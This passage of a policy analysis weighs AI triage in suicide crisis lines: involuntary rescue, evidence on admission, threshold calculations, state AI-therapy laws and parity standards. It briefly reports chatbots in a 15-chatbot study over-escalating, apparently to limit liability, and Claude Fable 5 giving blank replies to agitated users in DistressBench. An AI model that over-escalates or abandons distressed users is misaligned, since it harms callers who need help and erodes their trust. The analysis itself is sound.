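Few calls to 988 lead to involuntary active rescue, but it affects many people. In Drapeau's data, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on 16,402 of 1,968,317 calls, or 0.8%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports more than 15 million calls since the three-digit number launched in July 2022. At the same rate, that would be about 125,000 involuntary dispatches in four years. This estimate is rough because most of Drapeau's data predate 988 and many centres did not report any.

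The national figure of about 2% for all emergency dispatches seems believable, though critics think the official figures are too low. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a report by campaigners against involuntary rescue, cites a 2022 survey in which US states reported sending police on an average of 3.6% of crisis calls, and 17.3% in the highest state. But that average weights all states equally and includes centres outside the 988 network. The median state reported 2.0%, and in a more recent survey, NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), the median was 1%. A caller's chance of meeting police may still depend a great deal on where they live.

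Nobody has good figures on how many involuntary rescues involve police. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* notes that the Lifeline's data do not separate police from paramedics or other responders. This is a serious gap because the harm probably depends heavily on who arrives. In interviews for *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, people said ambulance crews mostly treated them well, while police ranged from hostile to kind. One participant recalled officers who beat and handcuffed them without asking questions and, on another occasion, two officers who spoke to them as someone who was frightened. These interviews can't establish how common each kind of treatment is.

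### The case for and against rescue without consent

The Lifeline acknowledges most of the harms that its critics describe. Its policy, described in 988 Lifeline's 2024 statement on police involvement, requires counsellors' training to cover injuries and deaths in police encounters, discrimination, trauma and shame. The training also covers ambulance and hospital bills and lost wages, which can worsen the money problems that contributed to the crisis. The arrival of police can expose a caller to further danger at home, for example from a violent partner.

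The Lifeline allows involuntary rescue as a last resort for three main reasons. People who call a suicide prevention line are usually ambivalent about dying. Severe distress can narrow their thinking until they cannot see alternatives. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may further impair their judgement. On this view, sending help against a caller's stated wishes may be what the caller would want an hour later.

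This argument is strong when an attempt is in progress, since the person may die if help is delayed. It is weaker for someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and calls to stay safe. One of the people Leigh and colleagues interviewed described using hotlines this way and being frustrated when counsellors became alarmed at the word "suicide".

Rescue may also come too late. Most 988 centres cannot trace a caller's precise location themselves and have to go through the 911 emergency system. Leigh and colleagues report that tracing a mobile phone can take from 15 minutes to several hours. When an attempt is already under way, keeping the caller talking may be the only way to help in time.

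### Whom hospital admission helps and harms

An involuntary rescue can end in an involuntary hospital stay, which seems to do some patients more harm than good. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom relatives, police or medical staff had referred as a danger to themselves or others. An emergency physician decides whether to hold each person, and some physicians hold people more readily than others. Patients are assigned to physicians almost at random, so those who see strict physicians and those who see lenient ones should be similar on average, and later differences in their outcomes can be attributed to the hospital stay.

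Emanuel and colleagues found that, for patients whom some physicians would have held and others released, involuntary admission raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also nearly doubled the chance of a charge for a violent crime. Admission disrupted people's work, earnings and housing, which may explain some of the harm. Some of the overdoses may have been accidental. The result does not apply to patients whom every physician would hold, but a change in the threshold would affect only borderline cases.

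Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, examined whether the effect of hospitalization differed between patients. They used records of 196,610 emergency and urgent care visits between 2010 and 2015 by veterans who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. Hospitals admitted the patient after 71.5% of the visits. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients' records, the risk of a suicide attempt over the next 12 months was 11.9% with admission and 12.0% without it.

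Although the overall difference was near zero, admission was associated with a 6.9 to 9.6 percentage point lower risk, depending on the diagnosis, among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day. For most patients who had only suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old, admission made no clear difference. When the researchers estimated the effect for each patient, admission was associated with a lower risk for 28.1% of patients and a higher one for 24.0%.

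These estimates come from observational data. Hospitals tend to admit the patients who worry clinicians most, and records may not capture everything the clinicians saw, so the study may underestimate the benefit of admission. The patients were also 90% men, with a median age of 53. Even so, the results suggest that identifying high-risk patients is not enough for triage, because two patients with the same risk may respond to admission in opposite ways. Ross and colleagues calculated that admitting patients according to their predicted benefit might reduce suicide attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%, but nobody has yet shown that such a rule works in practice.

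The high suicide rate after discharge is weaker evidence against admission. *Beyond risk* cites a meta-analysis in which the rate in the first three months was about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for people admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Hospitals admit people who are already in severe danger, so the rate would be high even if admission helped. The rate may also reflect poor care after discharge.

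### Lost trust and concealment

About 1% of 988 calls end in an involuntary dispatch, but a much larger share of people fear that outcome. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults in which 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring police and 40% that it would lead to forced hospital care. CBS News gave the figure as about one in five, which is still far above 1%.

Some people say this fear would make them hide how suicidal they are. Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 people with experience of mental health crises. Of those who had used a hotline, 62.8% said they would not be comfortable sharing their level of distress or suicidality if the service could track their location. Of the 75 people who said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in future, 88% wanted to avoid emergency responders. The survey is some evidence that concealment happens, but its percentages are a poor guide to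 callers in general, because about half of the respondents were transgender and the funders included Trans Lifeline, a hotline that opposes involuntary rescue.

Over-escalation would cause under-escalation later if it led callers to conceal their risk. A caller who has had an unwanted visit from police may deny having a plan next time, and the counsellor will then rate the risk as low. An accuracy study would count a later suicide attempt as a missed case, without showing that the earlier police visit had contributed to it.

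Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale, since many people confide in them because no other person is listening. Someone might have been able to help Rottenberg if ChatGPT had alerted them, but she might not have confided in it if she had known it could alert anyone.

### Time taken from other callers

Over-escalation also harms people the system never flagged, because it takes up counsellors' time. Rescues take up an especially large amount of that time because they require follow-up and review.

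Small increases in workload can cause long delays when a service is nearly full. Suppose a chatbot answers first and passes some callers to a team of counsellors that can handle 20 conversations an hour. If it passes on 16 callers an hour, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes. At 19 an hour, the average wait is 57 minutes. The three extra callers may include someone in serious danger, but callers now wait almost five times as long on average, and some people at risk will hang up.

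*When AI Listens First* (2026) analyses this problem with a more detailed mathematical model of a helpline, in which the AI both assesses callers and offers emotional support. Once the model included waiting and abandoned calls, more accurate triage or better AI support did not always improve the service. Under fairly mild assumptions, developers did best by putting all their effort into either triage or support, depending on which was more effective and how far each helped the other. These results come from a theoretical model rather than a real helpline, but they show why a crisis line should measure waiting times and lost callers as well as the accuracy of its flags.

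### Trusted contacts

Some responses can involve another person without sending strangers to someone's home. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that lets users name a trusted person the chatbot can contact if the user is in distress. Because users choose the contact in advance, the feature is much less coercive than a police visit. A false alarm would usually mean an awkward or worrying conversation with a friend.

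The feature helps only people who have set it up. Setup may be difficult for someone in crisis (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). OpenAI could reduce this problem by offering setup to all users when they are well. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people turn to chatbots because they feel that they are a burden to others. Those people may not want to name anyone, which is a harder problem to solve.

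A trusted contact also has no training and may be asleep or respond badly. The feature therefore seems best suited to risks that warrant someone checking on the user but not an ambulance.

### Deriving the threshold probability

The threshold probability expresses these trade-offs as a single number. Suppose a crisis line is considering some response for a caller whose chance of a suicidal act is *p*. If she would otherwise go on to a suicidal act, the response does her a certain amount of good on balance, the benefit. If she would not, it only does harm. The line should respond when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

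*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm.

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > harm ÷ (harm + benefit).

If a necessary follow-up call does 49 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%, and the line should accept up to 49 unnecessary calls for each necessary one. If a necessary police visit does four times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, and the line should accept up to four unnecessary visits for each necessary one. These ratios are illustrative, since no study has measured them.

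Net benefit uses the threshold to score a whole triage method:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × *p*t/(1 − *p*t).

TP is the number of correct flags (true positives), FP is the number of false flags (false positives), n is the number of people assessed, and *p*t is the threshold probability. The last fraction is the harm of a false flag divided by the benefit of a correct one, so multiplying the number of false flags by it gives the number of correct flags they cancel out. At a threshold of 10%, nine false flags cancel out one correct flag.

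### One scale, three responses

The Beijing hotline's risk scale shows how the best policy changes with the threshold. At its estimated accuracy, and with about 7% of callers going on to a suicidal act within 12 months, the scale would correctly flag about 39.5 of every 1,000 callers as high-risk and wrongly flag about 233.4. The table compares responding only to flagged callers with responding to everyone and to no one.

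| Threshold | False flags that cancel one correct flag | Respond to everyone | Respond to flagged callers | Respond to no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.033 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.163 | −0.019 | 0 |

At a 2% threshold, the response does so little harm that the hotline should offer it to everyone, whatever their score. At 10%, the scale is the best of the three policies. Per 1,000 callers, the harm from its 233.4 false flags offsets the benefit of about 26 of its 39.5 correct ones, leaving a net benefit equivalent to 14 correct flags and no false ones. At 20%, even flagged callers are too unlikely to go on to a suicidal act to justify a response, so the hotline should not respond on the basis of the score.

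The same score can therefore justify a follow-up call but not a police dispatch. The risk is about 14% among callers flagged as high-risk and about 4% among the rest, so the flag is useful only when the threshold for a response lies between those figures. If the threshold is lower, the hotline should give that response to every caller, and if it is higher, to none.

Using all three of the scale's levels would improve the decision slightly. Only 1.3% of low-risk callers went on to a suicidal act, so at a 2% threshold the hotline could call just the moderate-risk and high-risk groups. A model that reliably estimated each caller's probability of a suicidal act would be more useful still, because the hotline could then set a different threshold for each type of response.

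A more accurate model would also widen the range of thresholds at which a flag is useful. If ACD-SSRNet, the newest AI model tested on the Beijing calls, were as accurate among ordinary callers as it was in its test, it would make about 57 correct flags per 1,000 callers, with almost the same number of false ones. Its flag would be useful at thresholds from about 2% to just under 20%. That would improve decisions about follow-up calls and safety plans, but the flag would still not justify a response with a threshold of 20% or more.

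### What the calculation leaves out

The outcome in this example is a suicidal act at any time in the next 12 months, whereas active rescue is for people in danger now. If the risk among flagged callers were spread evenly over the year, it would be about 0.04% per day. The risk is probably higher soon after the call, but the hotline's accuracy figures do not show how much higher.

When a caller says that an attempt is in progress, the counsellor is recognising a present danger rather than predicting a future one, so even a threshold of 50% may be easy to meet. A scale's poor prediction over 12 months is not an argument against dispatching help then.

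The calculation also assumes that the response works. Suppose a police visit does one-twentieth as much harm as a suicidal act, and everyone visited suffers that harm. If visits prevent a quarter of the suicidal acts that would otherwise follow, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. If they prevent only a tenth, the threshold rises to 50%. If they prevent fewer than one in twenty, no level of risk justifies a visit.

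Evidence about benefit can therefore matter more than evidence about risk. If Ross and colleagues' estimates are right, admitting a patient who attempted suicide within the past day lowers the risk of another attempt by about 7 to 10 percentage points. Admission is then worthwhile if its other harms are less than about 7–10% of the harm of an attempt. For most patients with only suicidal thoughts, the estimated reduction was close to zero, so even a small harm from admission would outweigh the benefit, however high their risk.

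Net benefit also leaves out some people, such as callers who give up waiting and people who stop calling because they fear the police. Including them would raise the threshold for active rescue. But the example counts a survived attempt the same as a death. If a response were especially good at preventing deaths, its benefit would be larger and its threshold lower.

Choosing a threshold also means deciding whose judgement of harm and benefit should count. An institution may fear blame for a death more than blame for an unnecessary admission. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes hospitals that use risk assessments mainly to manage their own liability and admit patients who may not benefit. Lawsuits over missed warnings could similarly lead chatbot companies to escalate too often. The chatbots in the 15-chatbot study tended to over-escalate, which would fit that explanation,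 but the study did not examine why.

Services could instead ask the people who use them, whose answers might be less one-sided than the public dispute suggests. In the survey by Leigh and colleagues, 61.9% of respondents thought callers should always be able to opt out of location tracking. More than a third did not, even though the group had strong reasons to distrust involuntary rescue.

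## Prohibiting AI from crisis decisions

A ban would stop AI from applying any of these thresholds itself. Several US states have restricted AI in mental health care since 2025, but their laws mostly concern therapy and companion chatbots and barely address crisis lines' triage decisions. England instead has guidance against clinicians using any tool to predict suicide, which would rule out predictions from AI as well as from questionnaires.

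### Laws that reserve therapy for people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

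The clause on mental states makes no exception for a professional who checks the result, so it restricts more than autonomous AI. Suicidal intent is presumably a mental state, so a psychologist who used software to scan a transcript for signs of it could break the law even if she made every decision herself. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, points out that the act does not count physicians as licensed professionals, so a psychologist and a psychiatrist who see the same patient face different rules.

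The Illinois act mentions neither crisis lines nor triage. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, which could include answering a crisis call. But that reading would also bar unlicensed volunteers from answering crisis calls, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. A volunteer line that uses software to order its queue is therefore probably outside the act, as is a general chatbot that nobody offers as therapy.

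The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Mental health clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and managing records. Under this wording, a psychiatrist in a Nevada hospital could not consult an AI suicide risk score while treating a patient. An emergency physician apparently could, because the only doctors on the bill's list of mental health providers are psychiatrists.

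Two of the 2026 laws give professionals more freedom to use AI. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists death by suicide among the harms it is meant to prevent. It bars companies from offering mental health services unless a professional provides them, but the professional may use AI tools if she reviews and approves the services. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) bars professionals from letting AI talk therapeutically with a client unless the professional takes part in real time. It allows AI to collect intake questionnaires. It also exempts safety-planning tools and crisis directories if they don't diagnose or treat and they tell users that they are not a substitute for clinical care.

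Colorado's law prohibits a company from claiming that its AI system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist. The law does not stop the company from offering a chatbot that makes no such claim, although Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes it as prohibiting AI therapy chatbots.

### Laws that require a crisis protocol

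Other states allow chatbots to talk with suicidal users but regulate what happens next. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a service such as 988. Aldhalimi reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

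A complete prohibition would forbid what these laws require, because a chatbot that recognises suicidal thoughts and shows a crisis number has made a triage decision without a human. That decision is crude, since the laws set the same minimum response for a passing thought and an attempt in progress.

From July 2027, California operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This count will be hard to interpret because it doesn't measure whom the chatbot missed or whether anyone used the referral. An operator whose chatbot showed a crisis line to every user would report a very high count.

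It is unclear whether California's law covers general chatbots. The law applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits that description, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims thinks the law may cover chatbots not designed for purely social use. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted companion products such as Replika with "general-use models such as ChatGPT".

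The table compares the main laws in force in December 2026.

| State | In force since | AI acting without a professional | AI assisting a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Barred if specifically programmed for mental health care | Administrative tasks only |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Barred if offered as therapy | Mostly paperwork; no detection of mental states |
| New York | November 2025 | Companions allowed with a crisis protocol | Not covered |
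| California | January 2026 | Companions allowed with a crisis protocol | Not covered |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Barred from providing mental health services | Allowed with review and approval |
| Maine | July 2026 | Barred from providing therapy | Recommendations allowed with review |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Companies may not present it as psychotherapy | Allowed with review |

Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of the year. Many take effect later, with WashU Law listing January 2027 for Oregon and Washington and July 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska. Oregon's law requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a crisis referral, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The federal government could still challenge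 some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force for that purpose, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that by mid-2026 the Justice Department had done little beyond a case in Colorado.

None of these laws is written for software that orders a crisis line's queue, and a line's own rules may matter more. The 988 Lifeline's safety policy requires a counsellor to do the safety assessment and a supervisor to review a rescue, so a centre that handed either task to software would seem to violate the policy.

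### England's rule against predicting suicide

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, published a guideline on self-harm in 2022 that restricts prediction by anyone. It tells staff not to use risk assessment tools, scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. The NHS guidance *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) takes the same position. Both documents tell clinicians what good practice is, but neither is a law with fines attached.

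The psychiatrist Gregory Carter and the biostatistician Matthew Spittal had set out the reasoning in a 2018 editorial, also called *Suicide Risk Assessment*. Both had worked on the meta-analyses of scales and clinicians' predictions described earlier. They start from the low PPV of any prediction of a rare outcome. If a hospital gives care only to its high-risk group, most of those who receive care would not have harmed themselves, and many who will harm themselves receive none.

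Clinicians might not notice that their risk ratings are poor. Of 1,000 patients treated in hospital for self-harm, about 17 die by suicide within a year. A clinician who rates most of them low-risk and sends them home will see no death in about 98% of cases, and will probably conclude that the ratings are good. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it judged its system by the number of deaths it heard about.

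As a rule of thumb, Carter and Spittal want a PPV above 80% before a risk category decides who gets an intervention. No AI model described so far comes close to that among ordinary patients or callers. ACD-SSRNet's PPV would be about 20% among ordinary callers to the Beijing hotline. To reach 80% with the same sensitivity, it would have to falsely flag about 14 callers per 1,000 instead of about 230.

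That rule of thumb is too strict for harmless responses, and Carter and Spittal accept a lower figure when an intervention is cheap, effective and unlikely to do harm. But a service can often offer such help to everyone, and risk categories are too inaccurate to justify coercion. The dispute is therefore mainly about useful but scarce help, such as a course of therapy.

To allocate scarce help, Carter and Spittal would have clinicians ask what each patient needs, which of their problems can change and which proven treatments are available. A patient may need help with physical illness or money problems whether or not they are likely to attempt suicide. Ross and colleagues' study of veterans' hospital admissions supports this approach, because patients with similar risk seemed to respond to admission in opposite ways. A weakness of the approach is that when two patients need the last therapy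 place, clinicians forbidden to rank them by risk may still do so privately, where nobody can check their accuracy.

This reasoning applies whether a person or a machine makes the prediction. An English hospital that copied REACH VET, the VA program that selects patients for outreach by predicted risk, would be using a risk tool to decide who gets care. A chatbot that withheld a crisis number because it had scored the user as low-risk would be doing the same, although NICE wrote its guideline for health and care staff, not chatbot companies. The rule would not cover software that recognised a message about an attempt in progress, because that software would be reporting a present danger. Nor would it cover software that asked patients about their needs or helped them draft a safety plan.

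The English rule also makes it less relevant whether an AI can sort patients by predicted risk as well as clinicians do, because clinicians have been told to stop sorting patients this way.

### The case for a ban

Some triage errors are irreversible. A person may die after a missed warning or be injured during an unnecessary police visit. People often make these errors too, but a counsellor can notice a change in someone's voice late in a call, and a supervisor can overrule the counsellor. Nobody can overrule an autonomous system unless its designers give someone that role.

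Scale makes this worse. A fault in a chatbot repeats wherever the same conditions arise, whereas a poor counsellor affects only the callers on their own shifts, and other counsellors make different mistakes. Roughly 1.35 million people a week show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If an update caused it to mishandle an extra 1% of them, about 13,500 people a week would be affected until someone noticed. The blank replies that Claude Fable 5 gave to agitated users in DistressBench show that such faults occur and can be concentrated among particular kinds of people. A company can also correct its model everywhere at once, which no crisis line can do with its counsellors, so the argument from scale is strongest where nobody is monitoring results.

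Three Irish professional bodies, the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, IACP and PSI, object in *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026) that an AI therapist has no legal or ethical duty to alert others to a risk, and no ability to do so. The point about ability is now partly out of date, since ChatGPT can contact a trusted person whom the user has named. The point about duty still holds, because a chatbot has no licence that it could lose, as a therapist can, for ignoring a suicidal patient. Legislatures could solve this without a ban by making companies liable, as California has begun to do, but a family may have to spend years in court to find out whether the company was at fault.

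Consent is also difficult to obtain. The Illinois act requires explicit, specific written consent before a professional uses AI on a recorded therapy session, and agreeing to general terms of use does not count. Someone in a suicidal crisis can hardly give that kind of consent. Doctors often give emergency treatment without consent, but they do so when they have good reason to think the treatment will work, and there is less reason to think that AI triage will work.

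Supporters of bans also value human contact for its own sake. LifeLine International, a network of crisis lines, says in its *Policy Statement on Suicide Prevention* (2024) that "the simple act of human interaction" can change a suicidal person's future. The Irish bodies similarly consider the relationship between therapist and client the most important influence on the outcome of therapy. This is a good reason to keep humans in the conversation, but a much weaker reason to ban software from prioritizing the queue, since software that finds the most urgent texter gets that person to a human sooner.

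### The case against a ban

A ban protects people only if something better replaces the AI. Many crisis contacts go unanswered, and a rule requiring human assessment does not help a person who reaches nobody. The problem is worse in poor countries. At a World Health Assembly side event in May 2026, Saisha M of the Mariwala Health Initiative warned that referral has limited value without a working, adequately resourced health system (IASP, *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79*, 2026).

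Many people will use chatbots whatever the law requires of therapists. In a US survey that Aldhalimi cites, 13% of 1,058 adolescents and young adults had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those had found it helpful. This suggests that they will keep asking, though it doesn't show that the advice was safe. Aldhalimi notes that where a state restricts only clinicians, patients can leave the clinic and turn to an unregulated chatbot.

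Some bans may push people towards less suitable chatbots. Under Nevada's bill, a company that worked with clinicians to build a chatbot for people in crisis could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation, because it had programmed the system for mental health care. A general chatbot could keep answering the same people as long as its company did not claim to offer care. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that the bill could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The two sides dispute whether such a treatment exists, but the bill would make it hard to find out in Nevada because it has no exception for research.

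Illinois has no such exception either. Colorado and Vermont exempt studies under ethical review, and Orrick lists a similar exemption in Maine. Without a research exemption, a ban justified by a lack of evidence makes it harder to gather the evidence that could end it.

A ban removes an AI's correct warnings as well as its errors. Suppose 100 callers are in danger and counsellors recognise 60 of them. Software that caught half of the people the counsellors missed would bring the total to 80, and a ban would lose those 20. Counsellors might become less careful once they had the software, but they would have to recognise fewer than 20 of the callers themselves before the combined total fell below 60. The example overstates the likely benefit, because a model trained on counsellors' ratings would tend to miss the same people they do, and because false alerts take up time. But it shows that software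 can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the counsellors it assists.

### Where professional bodies stand

In their press release, *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI 'therapy'* (2026), the three Irish bodies, which say they represent 14,300 mental health professionals, call for legislation against AI therapy. They accept AI for administration, training therapists with simulated clients and pointing people to services. They also accept "approved/regulated psychotherapeutic tools", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that AI cannot replace or augment therapists. They do not discuss crisis lines or queues.

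NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, supports Nevada's bill in *AI regulation in Nevada*. Professional bodies know the work well, but they also have an interest in who is allowed to do it. When the Illinois licensing department announced the signing of that state's law, it gave protecting therapists' jobs as one reason for it (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). That does not make the safety arguments wrong, but it is a reason to judge them by their evidence rather than by how many professionals endorse them.

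The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), whose members come from more than 80 countries, has not called for a ban. Its *Policy Positions* listed no position on AI as of May 2026. IASP's later *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* describes a taskforce that will develop position statements. IASP's public statements favour regulating how companies design chatbots. After the World Health Assembly event, it called for chatbots to hand people over to trained humans, through a clear process with enough resources behind it, instead of just showing a disclaimer or some hotline numbers. By that standard, the referral notices that California and New York require are not enough.

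Crisis lines would have to receive those handoffs. In IASP's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026), Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line, which co-hosted the event, welcomed referrals from chatbots but complained that they were developing "without coordination, clinical standards, or resources". She wants AI to serve human support. Crisis Text Line has used a model to order its queue since at least 2017, so it could lose that tool under a ban that covered assistance.

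### Banning decisions or banning assistance

Vermont's law bars AI from making decisions autonomously but allows it to assist if a professional reviews and approves what it contributes. The protection this offers depends on how thorough the review is. The law would treat a supervisor's approvals as human decisions whether she receives 20 flags an hour, which leaves three minutes for each, or 200, which leaves 18 seconds. With 200, she will probably approve most of them unread.

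Queue ordering is difficult to classify as either assistance or an autonomous decision. Crisis lines present it as assistance because a counsellor eventually speaks to everyone who stays on the line. But nobody approves each texter's place in the queue, so the model's ranking alone determines who waits, and someone ranked too low may give up before a human can correct the error. If a ban on autonomous decisions covered queues, most lines would have to return to answering people in order of arrival. Someone attempting suicide could then wait behind several people in no immediate danger.

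One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested treating a chatbot as a "gatekeeper", the suicide-prevention term for a member of the public trained to ask about suicidal thoughts and direct people to care. A teacher or barber in that role doesn't need a clinical licence, because gatekeepers do not decide on treatment. A ban based on that distinction would let a chatbot ask and refer, but would leave decisions about admission, discharge and rescue to people.

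The case for a ban is strongest for active rescue without consent, because the harm can be severe, the person has not agreed, and a human can usually review a single case within minutes. A ban would also disrupt little at present, since Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no chatbot company that was passing self-harm cases to police as of February 2026. The case is weakest for a prompt to a counsellor to ask one more question, since an error would waste a few seconds and the counsellor still decides.

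## Requiring AI to match human performance

The human-parity standard, under which AI may triage people once it matches human performance, is less precise than it sounds. Whether an AI system passes can depend on which humans it is compared with, which task they perform, which answers are treated as correct, and which errors count most.

### What "as good as a human" leaves open

The AI could be compared with an average counsellor, a trained specialist, or whatever help the person at risk would otherwise get, which is sometimes none. The fairest comparison is usually with whatever the AI would replace. Software that takes over trained counsellors' calls should have to match those counsellors, while software that answers only when every counsellor is busy should be compared with leaving the caller to wait.

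Whether AI matches human performance depends on the task and the answer key. Triage combines several skills, and a model that rates a recorded call as well as the counsellor did has matched only one of them, because the counsellor also got the caller to talk. If the counsellors' own ratings are the answer key, counsellors score 100% by definition and AI can at best tie with them.

Comparing AI with counsellors also requires deciding how to weigh missed cases against false flags. Suppose counsellors are about as accurate as the Beijing hotline's scale, with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 75%, while an AI system has 46% and 85%. Among 1,000 callers, 70 of whom go on to a suicidal act, the AI would miss seven more of the 70 but make 93 fewer false flags, or about 13 fewer for each extra miss. For a response with a threshold probability of 5%, 19 false flags cancel out the benefit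 of one correct flag, so the counsellors are better. At a threshold of 10%, nine false flags are enough to cancel it out, so the AI is better.

The table suggests a reasonable comparison for four uses of AI.

| Use of AI | What it should have to match | Answer key | Most serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a text queue | Answering in order of arrival | Which texters turn out to be in immediate danger | Ranking someone in danger too low |
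| Advising a counsellor | The same counsellors without it | What callers later do | Leading a counsellor to drop a correct concern |
| Answering when no counsellor is free | Waiting or hanging up | Whether callers reach help and stay safe | Putting someone off waiting for a counsellor |
| Recommending a police dispatch | A counsellor and a supervisor together | Whether the caller was in immediate danger | Either a missed attempt or an unnecessary visit |

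### The help people actually get

The 988 Lifeline's figures show how often the alternative to AI is a wait or no help. GAO found that the Lifeline's counsellors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, up from about 83% in July 2022. About 46,000 calls still went unanswered that month, although some of those callers will have changed their minds or lost the connection. Depending on the month, counsellors answered between 82% and almost 100% of texts, after an average wait of between 44 seconds and more than 12 minutes.

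The human baseline keeps changing, so a comparison with the human service of 2022 would already be out of date. KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary* gives a disconnection rate of 9% for all contacts, compared with 30% before the 988 number existed. But KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contact volume in March 2026 was nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that 71% of centres responding to a federal survey had staffing problems.

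Most people in crisis don't contact 988. In *Mental health crises and help-seeking among US adults in 2024-2025*, Anderson, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,916 adults, 8.9% of whom reported a mental health crisis in the past year. Of those, 72.6% had sought help, and 17.5% of the help-seekers had contacted 988. That means about 13% of people in crisis contacted 988, though this figure rests on only about 22 respondents. Contact records also suggest limited reach. In *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) estimated that 1.6% of the US population, or about 5.4 million people, used the line in 2024, assuming 1.5 contacts per person. GAO puts the number of adults and adolescents with serious thoughts of suicide that year at 16.9 million, so 988 reached less than a third of them even if everyone who contacted it was suicidal.

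Some people cannot get crisis care, and others do not know about it, feel ashamed or doubt that it would help, according to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025). In a University of Michigan survey, 69% of older adults had not heard of the 988 crisis line. In NORC's *After 3 Years, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Still Largely Unknown*, only 48% of adults said they would contact it if they had suicidal thoughts. *Measuring Whether Behavioral Health Crisis Systems Reach People in Need* (Anderson, 2026) points out that answer rates leave out everyone who never calls, so a line can get busier while reaching a smaller share of the people who need it.

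By a rough calculation, 988 would identify between six and seven of every 100 people heading for a suicidal act if 13 of them contacted it, counsellors answered 90% of those contacts, and the counsellors' ratings had a sensitivity of 56%. AI would therefore need a sensitivity of 56% to match counsellors on answered calls, but would need to identify only 6–7% of everyone at risk to match 988 as a whole. The lower figure leaves out doctors, relatives and friends, who were the most common sources of help in the Anderson survey.

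### The case for parity

If AI makes the same errors as counsellors at the same rate, refusing to use it protects nobody, because counsellors will make those errors instead, and it can leave people without help. Suppose 1,000 people call a crisis line and 70 of them will go on to a suicidal act. Counsellors answer 900 of the calls and identify 56% of the 63 people at risk among them, or about 35. If an equally accurate AI system took the 100 unanswered calls, it would identify about four of the remaining seven.

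Even a system with 40% sensitivity would identify about three of the seven. Requiring AI to match human performance is therefore stricter than necessary when the alternative is an unanswered call, as long as the AI's false flags do little harm and it doesn't draw people away from counsellors.

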